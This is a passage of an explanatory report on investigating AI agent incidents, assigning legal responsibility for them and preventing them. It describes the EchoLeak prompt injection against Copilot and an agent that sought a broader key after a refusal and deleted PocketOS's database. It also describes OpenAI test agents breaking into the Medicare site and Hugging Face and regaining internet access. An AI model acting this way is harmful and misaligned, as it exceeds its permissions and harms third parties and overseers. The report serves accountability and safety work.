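Even a reliable causal share does not measure blame, because it leaves out what people knew, what they had a duty to do and how easily they could have acted differently. If Alder Timber had not sent its invoice, the firm would not have paid the wrong company, so adding the invoice to the list would give it as large a share as the agent's mistake, even though the supplier did nothing wrong. Leaving a second, unlimited key in a readable file may be the most careless act in the example, but its share is only 1/12. If the firm had put a limit on its main key, that share would have risen to 1/3, though whoever left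 the second key there would have behaved no worse.

### What investigators need to know

Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for listing the conditions. They sort possible causes into three types and link each type to the records that would confirm or rule it out. They adapted the idea from methods for studying human error, including one that aviation accident investigators use.

| Type of cause | What it covers | Records that help to identify it |
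|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, the scaffold | System prompts, logs of the scaffold's parts, technical documents, lists of recent changes |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available to the agent | The user's requests, what the agent read, the tools' versions, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

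The model's reasoning and actions help to identify all three types of cause. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only for visible flaws in an agent's behaviour and do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does. They accept that some causes fit more than one type. MJ Rathbun's personality file is hard to classify because it worked both as a system prompt and as a memory that the agent could rewrite.

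They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and documents. Security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential information without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. Under the OECD's definitions, the flaw was a hazard unless someone used it to cause harm.

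Ezell and colleagues could identify one cause of each type from public information. Copilot's scaffold did not stop the malicious instructions from reaching the model or the confidential information from leaving. An attacker could place text in an inbox that Copilot read. The model then either failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

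Those last two possibilities suggest different repairs. If the model could not tell that the instructions came from outside, clearly marking outside text might help. If it could tell and complied anyway, marking would make little difference, and Microsoft would have to change how the model responds or block the action with a control outside the model. To tell which happened, investigators would need the email, the text that reached the model at each stage, the model's reasoning and its output. They would also need the record of changes to Copilot's defences to judge whether the repair addressed the cause.

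A model's written reasoning is valuable, but the reasons it gives can differ from what produced its answer. Even complete internal records may leave the cause uncertain. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had its own training records, but could say only that the combination of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part".

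Outsiders usually have much less information. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, which rarely include activity logs or details about the system and its tools. Such a database could put two crashes involving the same model of self-driving car in one category, even if one car misjudged a braking vehicle and the other misread a stop sign. Developers can investigate their own systems more thoroughly, but they have little incentive to publish what they find, as with Amazon's internal report.

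The logs needed to investigate an incident may also have been deleted or never stored. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage entirely. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full logs for an initial period, extending it if an incident needs more investigation, and keeping logs for longer where an agent handles risky work such as financial decisions. They acknowledge that this would reduce users' privacy, because the logs contain users' documents and messages. Organisations are also unsure how sharing a log would affect their legal liability, which discourages them from reporting in detail.

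### Can AI find the faulty step?

Even when the logs are complete, a long run can contain more text than anyone has time to read. Wijk and colleagues had agents read OpenAI's records for them, but those agents made mistakes. Researchers have been trying to automate a narrower task called failure attribution, in which a model reads the record of a failed run and names the step where it went wrong.

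*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a precise definition of root cause from earlier work, and this definition applies the but-for test to individual steps. An agent's action is a decisive error if the task succeeds when that action is replaced with a correct one, everything before it is kept the same, and the rest is run again. The root cause is the earliest decisive error in the run.

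An agent's choices are partly random, so a rerun can succeed by luck. Suppose ten harmless steps came before the real mistake, and a rerun from any of them had a 30% chance of succeeding whatever the investigator changed. Testing each step once would wrongly identify at least one as the root cause 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Investigators can guard against this by repeating each test and comparing the results with plain reruns, as Paliskara and colleagues did when they tested a remedy for failed group bookings.

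*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the field's first widely used test. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, and people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. The models tested did better than random guessing. They found the decisive step more often when they read the record a piece at a time, and the responsible agent more often when they read it whole.

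According to *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), researchers report separate scores for identifying the agent and the step that caused a failure. The same agent may act many times in a run, so an answer can name the right agent but the wrong step. This makes the step harder to find. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a model that directly screened the records named the right agent in 53% of runs by hand-built teams of agents, but the right step in only 19%.

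Newer methods do better. Jin and colleagues developed one that examines a language model's internal activity as the model processes the record, and learns what distinguishes decisive errors from other steps. It beat the best earlier method by 5.65 percentage points on the first part of Who&When and by 9.19 on the second. The second part has only 58 runs, so the gain there amounts to about five runs.

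A method can score well on these tests without being able to find the cause of a failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined a later test, Who&When Pro, which creates failures by inserting an instruction into the agent's prompt at one step. In 310 of the 311 runs in one set, the step with the planted error was also the last step with any written reasoning. A rule that always picked the last step with reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time, without using what the reasoning said. General-purpose models found the faulty step in 56–59% of the same runs.

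Xu and Gao then trained models on the correct answers for these runs. The trained models scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. The general-purpose models lost at most 9 points, so they had not depended on the accidental clue. A developer who compared only the original scores would have picked the trained models, which did depend on it.

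Planted errors are also a poor guide to errors agents make on their own. Another test, AFTraj, contains 108 planted and 55 natural failures. Xu and Gao compared two language models with a simple program that uses only the words of the current step.

| Method | Planted errors found | Natural errors found | All errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple word-based program | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
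| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The simple program and GPT-4.1 tie overall only because of the particular mix of failures. The natural failures are more relevant, because nobody plants the error in a real incident. Each language model was right in 30 of the 55 natural cases. Every coding failure was planted, so the gap may also partly reflect the kind of task. More capable models exist and might do better.

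Harm with several causes is even harder to explain. In a test called Aegis, a method must name every agent at fault. On a score that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 got 50.0% and a program that blamed every agent got 49.2%, so a method can appear to handle shared causes by blaming everyone. When Xu and Gao counted only exactly correct sets, GPT-4.1 was right in 20.7% of cases and the program in 1.5%.

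Most tests avoid the difficulty of ambiguous causes by allowing only one answer per failure. In the three collections that *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses, every failed run has one decisive step and one responsible agent. *RecordRoute* (2026) mentions newer tests for ambiguous causes and for long runs.

Methods for tracing agent failures look for the cause inside the agent's run. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs and set aside 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. Excluding them makes sense when the goal is to improve the agent, but an incident investigator would have to keep them. Given the PocketOS log, such a tool could probably find the step at which the agent used the token. But an investigator would not learn from the log why a token made for web addresses could delete a database,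 or why the newest backup Crane could reach was three months old.

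## Who is responsible, morally and in law?

A complete account of what caused an incident does not settle who deserves blame or who should pay, and those two questions can have different answers. A company may have to pay for harm that nobody there could have foreseen, and a careless person may owe nothing because the law does not compensate the kind of loss they caused.

Suppose a housing company in an EU country uses an agent to run the hot water in 40 flats. One developer trained the model and built the agent around it, and the agent controls the boilers through a cloud platform. One evening a broken sensor reports that the water is cold. The agent sets a boiler to 80°C without checking a second, working sensor, and the platform, which has no upper temperature limit, accepts the setting. The platform sends the housing company's duty manager an alert with a stop button. She ignores it because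 most alerts are false, and the next morning the water scalds a tenant in the shower. The tenant's medical bills and lost wages come to €60,000.

### The problem of many hands

Any of the three companies could have prevented the injury, and each can blame the other two. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), the political theorist Dennis Thompson describes the same difficulty inside large organisations, which he calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a decision that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson thinks both usual responses are unfair. If individuals are punished, they may include people who could not have prevented the outcome, while blaming only the organisation treats all its members alike, whatever each did.

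Under the standard view that he defends, people are responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The duty manager meets both conditions. She could have prevented the scald by pressing the button, and nothing stopped her.

Now suppose the agent changes the setting at 6:50 a.m., the tenant gets into the shower at 7:00, and the alert arrives at 7:05. The duty manager could not have acted in time, so she is not responsible. Whoever at the housing company chose a system with no temperature limit might be.

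Thompson also examines excuses such as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If that excuse worked for one person, it would work for everyone, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient action been present. Neither of the building firm's two unlimited bank keys passed the but-for test, but both count as causes under Thompson's test because each would have been necessary if the other had not existed.

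Ignorance is no excuse if it results from negligence. An executive can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen it exactly, as long as they foresaw that mistakes of that kind were probable. By this standard, Anthropic could not plead ignorance that an agent might take credentials, because it had seen this happen in testing. It could more plausibly plead ignorance of the deletion that followed at PocketOS. People who say they had no choice usually mean that all their options were unpleasant. The finance manager, for example, could have asked for approvals of large payments only, so she did not have to choose between fifty approvals a week and none.

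Even so, the individual faults may add up to much less than the harm. Thompson proposes naming people in advance who must monitor how an organisation works and correct its weaknesses. If they fail, everyone knows whom to hold responsible. These overseers need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because people learn most about an organisation by working closely with its staff.

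Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, wants investigators to name who did what, even if nobody is punished. He criticises the official commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks for writing that "information was not shared" without saying who failed to share it. A reader could not tell from this which jobs to redesign.

The proposal suits a single organisation such as OpenAI, where one team had seen the agents' message board but the leaders handling a later outage had not heard of it. It is harder to apply to the PocketOS case, because nobody had authority over Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS together. In such cases only the law or a contract can assign the overseer's job.

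### The moral crumple zone

When many people contribute to a failure, most of the blame sometimes falls on one of them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over the technology, protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

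One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, which the operators needed to know, and the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters.

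In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. The safety features Volvo had built into the car would probably have stopped it, but they were switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The safety driver seems to have been looking down. But people are bad at watching an automated system for hours and then taking over in an instant, so Elish questions whether anyone should have given the driver that job.

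In the version of the hot-water incident where the alert came too late, blaming the duty manager would clearly make her a moral crumple zone. In the version where it came the evening before, she had real control and deserves some of the blame. How much she deserves depends on facts such as how many alerts she usually received, which a news report would probably leave out. Ignoring one alert was careless if she received three a week, but if she received 300 a night, the stop button gave her control in name only. Anthropic's experiment with professional testers suggests that many approval steps are closer to the case with 300 alerts.

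Amazon's phrase "user error, not AI error" could be another example, but outsiders cannot tell how much control the engineer had. An operator who switched off a working safeguard can also misuse the argument by claiming to be a scapegoat.

Blame sometimes falls on the manufacturer instead of the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians could not see the fault, and because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced it to the software. Moral crumple zones are more likely to form just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated. Her paper is about public blame, not legal liability, but she warns that people who believe an accident was their own fault may not use their legal rights.

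### Negligence, defective products and contracts

The scalded tenant has two main ways to claim compensation. One is negligence, where she must show that a company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused an injury the law recognises. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that Aaron Rieke, a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission, expects courts to look at a company's conduct rather than treat the model as the responsible party.

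The tenant has a fairly strong negligence claim against the housing company, because its duty manager ignored an alert. A claim against the developer is harder, because she would have to show what a careful developer would have tested. Careful companies can also cause accidents, and Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that an agent will harm outsiders. If every company took reasonable care and the tenant was still scalded, negligence law would leave her with the whole loss.

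Her other option is a product liability claim, which does not require proof that anyone was careless. She has to show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her injury. An agent that raises water to a scalding temperature because of one faulty sensor is probably defective. The platform's control software may be defective too, since it accepts any temperature.

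Contracts mainly decide which company bears the cost in the end. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the terms of one of the largest AI providers now make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan likewise makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent. If the housing company had signed such terms, it might be unable to recover anything from the developer. The tenant never signed them, so they would not normally limit her claim.

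If several companies are liable for the same harm, the law may make them jointly liable, so the victim can collect the full amount from any one of them. That company can then try to recover the others' shares.

### When the operator is anonymous or cannot pay

Joint liability matters most when one of the parties is missing. Suppose a court decides that the developer should bear 50% of the tenant's €60,000, the housing company 30% and the platform 20%.

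| Situation | Tenant receives if each pays only its own share | Tenant receives if all are jointly liable |
|---|---|---|
| All three can pay | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| The housing company is bankrupt | €42,000 | €60,000 |
| The housing company alone is liable, and is bankrupt | €0 | €0 |

In the second row, joint liability moves the missing €18,000 from the tenant to the two remaining companies. If they split it in proportion to their own shares, the developer pays €42,857 in total and the platform €17,143. This is hard on the platform, which contributed least, but otherwise the tenant would bear a loss she did nothing to cause.

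Joint liability does not help in the third row. If the duty manager had typed in 80°C herself and both products had worked correctly, there would be no other company to sue. Insurance would let the tenant be paid even though the housing company had no money, but Shavell showed that it does not always make the insured party more careful.

A person harmed by an agent online may not know who operates it, as with the agent MJ Rathbun. The victim then has to look for a company further up the supply chain, much as if the operator were bankrupt. That is difficult if the agent runs on free software and its operator switches between several companies' models.

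### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that companies first sell or put into service in the EU after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still govern earlier ones. An older agent can come under the new rules if its maker changes it substantially, including through a software update or the agent's own continuous learning. Since developers update agents often, many older agents may soon come under the new rules.

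Software now counts as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand is also liable, as is the maker of a defective component. The model inside an agent could be such a component. Even the housing company could count as a manufacturer if it had built the agent for its own use.

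Several provisions fit agents closely. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. Warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe, and courts must consider foreseeable misuse, such as mistakes by a user who loses concentration. A developer would therefore find it hard to rely on an approval step as a defence if it knew most people clicked through it. It could not use a contract to limit what it owes the tenant, or reduce the compensation by pointing out that the duty manager ignored an alert, although it could try to recover some of the money from the housing company afterwards.

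The rules on evidence account for how hard it is to investigate an agent from outside. The tenant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. But if she presents a plausible claim, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer does not comply, the court must presume that the agent was defective. If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its connection to the damage, is likely, and she does not have to explain how the model works inside. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

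However, a developer that never stored the agent's log has nothing to disclose. A court would presume a defect because of the missing log only if another law required the product to keep a log. The AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to keep logs, but not before December 2027.

The directive covers a narrower range of harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used purely for work, and loss of data not used for work. The table applies these limits to the kinds of harm described so far, as if each had happened in the EU under the new rules.

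| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The tenant's burns | Yes |
| PocketOS's deleted database | No, because it belonged to a company and was used for work |
| The building firm's £48,000 payment | No, because it is a purely financial loss |
| An agent's published attack on a person | Only if it causes medically recognised psychological harm |
| An agent that reads someone's private records | No, though data protection law may apply |

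The most common incidents caused by agents, lost business data and lost money, therefore fall mostly outside the directive. Victims have to rely on contract or negligence claims, where the outcome depends most on the terms that companies write for their customers.

An EU directive takes effect through national laws, and some countries are late. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Germany had made good progress while Spain was at an early stage. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft law by 4 December, five days before the deadline. Until a country passes its law, an injured person there generally cannot use the directive against a private company.

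Italy has gone further with a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives people harmed by AI a rebuttable presumption of causation and lets them claim directly from a liability insurer (Mondaq, *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*). The United Kingdom is still consulting. Its Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October to treat software and AI as products, but its final report is not due until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

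### Can a company blame its AI?

An early attempt to shift responsibility to an AI system involved a chatbot, not an agent. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay, arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded him 812.02 Canadian dollars, including fees. *AB 316* (2025), an analysis by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses for California's legislators, quotes the tribunal's view that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

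The same analysis reports no known case of a defendant winning with such a defence, but California passed AB 316 to rule it out. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts, a law firm. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Business groups had objected that the bill might prevent a company from presenting any evidence about an AI system, even to show that someone else was at fault. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, addresses this by allowing evidence about causation, foreseeability of the harm, and the fault of others. If the scalding had happened in California, the developer could not argue in its defense that the agent made the decision by itself, but it could still argue that nobody could have predicted the decision or that the duty manager should have pressed the button.

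AB 316 therefore changes less than it may seem to. It does not make a company liable without proof of carelessness or a defect, and defendants can still make much of the forbidden argument by claiming that the harm was unforeseeable. That claim is weaker for a developer whose own tests have shown similar behaviour.

Courts have ruled on few cases that involve agents. A German decision of June 2026 is relevant, though it concerns AI summaries in Google's search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court held Google liable for false summaries and rejected its defence that users could check the information themselves. The Canadian tribunal reasoned similarly. But both cases were about what a company had told people, and an agent that breaks into a server or changes a boiler setting raises different questions about foreseeability and control.

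### Who must report an incident, and how fast?

Compensation depends on someone learning that an incident happened. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require some companies to report incidents to the authorities. The table gives the main duties under the AI Act as adopted in 2024 and SB 53 as signed in September 2025.

| Who must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| EU: provider of a high-risk AI system | The national market surveillance authority | Within 15 days of learning of it, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
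| EU: organisation using a high-risk system | The provider first, then the authority | Immediately |
| EU: provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| California: developer of a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| California: the same developer, if death or serious injury is imminent | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

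High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure, or as safety parts of regulated products. Mondaq reports that the July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules in the first two rows will have little effect before then. Rules for general-purpose models already apply, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

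Most of the incidents described so far would not be harmful enough to require a report. Under the AI Act, a serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. SB 53 is narrower. It covers, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

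Both laws send the report to a public authority and not to the person or organisation that the agent harmed.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

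In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then turned to the Medicare site. There it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program's files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials.

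The government learned of this nearly three months later. The table uses Australian dates.

| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach, which it found by reviewing old test and training runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI investigated, then sent an email |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The warning made its way to the prime minister's office |

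Other reports say the notice took 84 days, because they count from 18 June, the date in the United States. OpenAI attributed the delay after August to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI then emailed a public inbox for security tips. The agency that runs Medicare checked the inbox once a day, and its staff did not see the email until the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

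The known harm was small, so the late notice matters mostly because of what could have happened in the meantime. Anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it all summer, and the agency could not repair a fault it did not know about. It also lost the chance to examine its systems while the traces were fresh. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also look at why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

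Because OpenAI didn't notice the breach at once, it also missed another example of a test agent attacking an outside organisation, more than three weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Had staff known, they might still have let the tests continue, as they did after the alert of 27 June.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only the delay between OpenAI discovering the breach and emailing the agency. If OpenAI had been obliged to report within 15 days of discovery, the email would have arrived by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A 24-hour deadline would have brought it forward by four weeks. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach or made the agency read the email sooner. SB 53 probably did not require a report, since nobody was injured. It is unclear whether the EU's rules cover an internal model and an incident in Australia.

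OpenAI has since adopted its own rules for publishing such cases. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that incidents affecting third parties go on the company's "Slow Track", partly for security reasons. Security is a good reason to delay publishing a weakness until its owner has repaired it, but not to delay warning the owner privately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded to Albanese that the company's procedures "were not up to scratch here", and an Australian minister conceded that her government could have managed the inbox better.

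Australian officials are also considering whether anyone committed a crime. That may be hard to prove because many offences require intent or recklessness. The experts Keith heard warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful.

### Should liability fall on developers, operators or both?

The main argument for making developers liable is that they know most about how an agent behaves and can correct a fault for every customer at once. In an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament, Socialist and Green members called for a new law to make developers liable. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that if a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The European Commission had proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022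 but withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

The comparison with a charger works well for the hot-water agent, which did something dangerous in ordinary use. It is less convincing where the operator's choices mattered more. A charger's maker knows what people will plug into it, but a developer doesn't know which keys an operator will leave where an agent can use them. A user may also deliberately tell an agent to do harm.

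Centre-right members replied that Europe needs less regulation. Arba Kokalari of Sweden said that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. The Act lets authorities fine companies but does not give victims a right to compensation. The new product liability rules do, but they leave out purely financial losses. They may also fail to cover agents in internal tests, because they apply only to products that a company has sold or put into service. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare site were in internal tests. Van Sparrentak wants her proposed law to cover testing and development, which would close that gap.

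One argument for making operators liable is that they choose the agent's task, access and level of supervision, and they benefit from its work. But operators often know little about the model, and the smallest could not pay for the damage from a serious accident. If operators alone were liable, developers would have less reason to fix faults, and operators would become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over.

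Holding both liable protects victims best and gives every company that could have prevented the harm a reason to act, but working out each company's share is costly. If courts divided each loss equally, they would recreate the problem Holmstrom found in teams. Dividing the loss by who controlled the missing safeguard would work better, but only where good records show who that was.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026. According to Dickinson Wright, the bill would allow civil and criminal cases against both those who build agents and the businesses that run them when the agents hack into other systems. It has not become law.

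Joint liability is hardest on small companies, because a victim may claim the whole loss from a firm that contributed only a little. The European Union directive offers a limited remedy by letting a larger manufacturer waive, in a contract, its right to recover money from a small software company whose component it uses. The manufacturer must agree to this, and the victim can still sue the small company directly.

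Volunteers who write open-source software get more protection. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so the author of a free agent scaffold would not be liable for what strangers do with it. A company that builds the scaffold into a commercial product is liable for its defects. This division is reasonable because the company, unlike the volunteer, earns money from the software and can often control how people use it. It leaves a gap when someone downloads the free software and runs it directly, because no company is then responsible for the scaffold. Modified models raise a similar problem, since several people may have changed a model before it caused harm.

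Compulsory insurance could fill part of this gap for operators who can be identified. Keith reports a proposal to model it on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on insurance for nuclear accidents. But nuclear plants are few and easy to find, while anyone with a personal computer can run an agent.

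## Which measures would have stopped these incidents, and at what cost?

Liability and insurance can give companies a reason to prevent harm, but the companies still have to know which precautions work. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, points out that there are often many stages at which someone could have prevented the same harm. The options depend on who is acting. A cloud host can delay a deletion, for example, but only its customer can keep a key out of an agent's reach.

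### Platforms: narrow keys and delayed deletion

A platform can apply least privilege by limiting what a key can do, what it applies to and how long it lasts. The building firm's bank, for instance, could issue a key that allows payments only to listed suppliers, up to £5,000 at a time, and expires every evening. The bank would have refused the £48,000 payment. It would still have paid £3,000 to the wrong one of two listed suppliers, because least privilege doesn't detect a mistaken payment that is within the key's limits.

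An expiry date on a key limits how long it is useful if lost, and makes the agent collect its current permissions before it continues. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, give the example of a company that authorises a buying agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. They recommend checking the agent's authority before every sensitive action. When one agent passes work to another, it should pass on only the permissions the task needs.

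Short-lived keys would have made the Hugging Face break-in harder. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user keys in a public dataset. Keys that expired within an hour would probably have been useless by then. But expiry doesn't help when a fault lets agents get new keys. The day before, agents had obtained year-long tokens from OpenAI's package store without logging in. If those tokens had expired sooner, the agents could have requested more.

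Keys with narrow permissions take longer to set up and cause more refused actions. A refusal can lead an agent to look for a broader key, as happened at PocketOS.

Platforms can also delay deletions, as Railway now does for 48 hours. This mainly requires more storage. If customers delete 1% of their data each day, a two-day delay means storing about 2% more. The platform also needs a separate route for data that someone must erase at once, such as private records, and an agent should not be able to use that route on its own. Delaying deletions does not help with payments, published posts or stolen files.

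### Agent makers: confirmation outside the model

An agent maker can build the scaffold to hold an irreversible action until a person approves it. The approval has to come through a channel the agent cannot use, such as an app on the person's phone. The request for approval should describe the effect, such as "delete the live database and its recent backups", instead of showing a line of code with a volume number.

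The scaffold first has to detect that an action is irreversible. At PocketOS, it would have had to infer this from the text of a web request. Railway was better placed to ask for confirmation because it knew which volume it was deleting. Agent makers can detect such actions more reliably in tools they have built themselves.

For deals between companies, Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents state the terms in a fixed format before committing, followed by a cooling-off period in which the people in charge can step in. This delays every deal, including the many that nobody would want to cancel.

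### Operators: separate systems, outside backups and staged autonomy

Separating test systems from live ones works only if the keys are separate too. PocketOS had a staging environment, but a key on the same machine worked in production. Test systems can also have unintended internet connections. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used one during a test to look for answers on GitHub. Full separation means maintaining a second system and can make tests less realistic.

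A backup held by another company, under a key the agent could not reach, would have let PocketOS recover most of its data by itself. The operator has to pay for the storage and practise restoring from the backup.

Staged autonomy means starting an agent with harmless actions and allowing more as it proves reliable. Reid and colleagues recommend beginning in a sandbox with few agents and few permitted actions. The building firm might let its agent draft payments at first, then send small ones, and later large ones.

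A good early record is weak evidence about rare mistakes, however. The firm's agent selects the wrong payee once in 200 payments. In a four-week trial of 200 payments, the chance that it makes no such mistake is

(199 / 200)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

More than a third of such trials would therefore look perfect. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000, the firm would need about 3,000 payments without a mistake, which would take 60 weeks. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model, and the firm would have to start counting again. The agent's surroundings also change. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a booking agent tested alongside a handful of other agents competes with dozens six months later. Operators should therefore consider how much harm each new permission could do, not just how many tasks the agent has completed.

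### Organisations: someone who can stop a run

An organisation can make a named person responsible for stopping an agent and give them the technical means to do it. As with the safety lead in teams of agents, naming someone makes it clear whose job it is. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. The company is now specifying who can pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. It is also building tools to halt all tests of a given type at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

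Stopping one agent may not stop the others it has started. Reid and colleagues recommend that the shutdown signal pass down to all of them, and that each agent also have a time limit in case the signal fails.

Being able to stop a run helps only if the harm develops slowly enough for someone to step in. OpenAI's agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers more than 76 hours later. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and its new pause rule gives them another 30 minutes. That would have been fast enough in July, provided the monitor detected the activity early. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to stop it.

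After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The company reported significant costs and delays to its research. A pause of a few hours on 27 June would have been far less disruptive, though it might not have been enough.

### Matching monitoring to the risk

Real-time failure detection uses software to watch an agent at work, flag unusual behaviour, and either stop the agent or call a person. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025) proposes basing the amount of monitoring on three factors.

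| Factor | More monitoring | Less monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Handles financial data, alters critical systems | Summarises text, schedules meetings |
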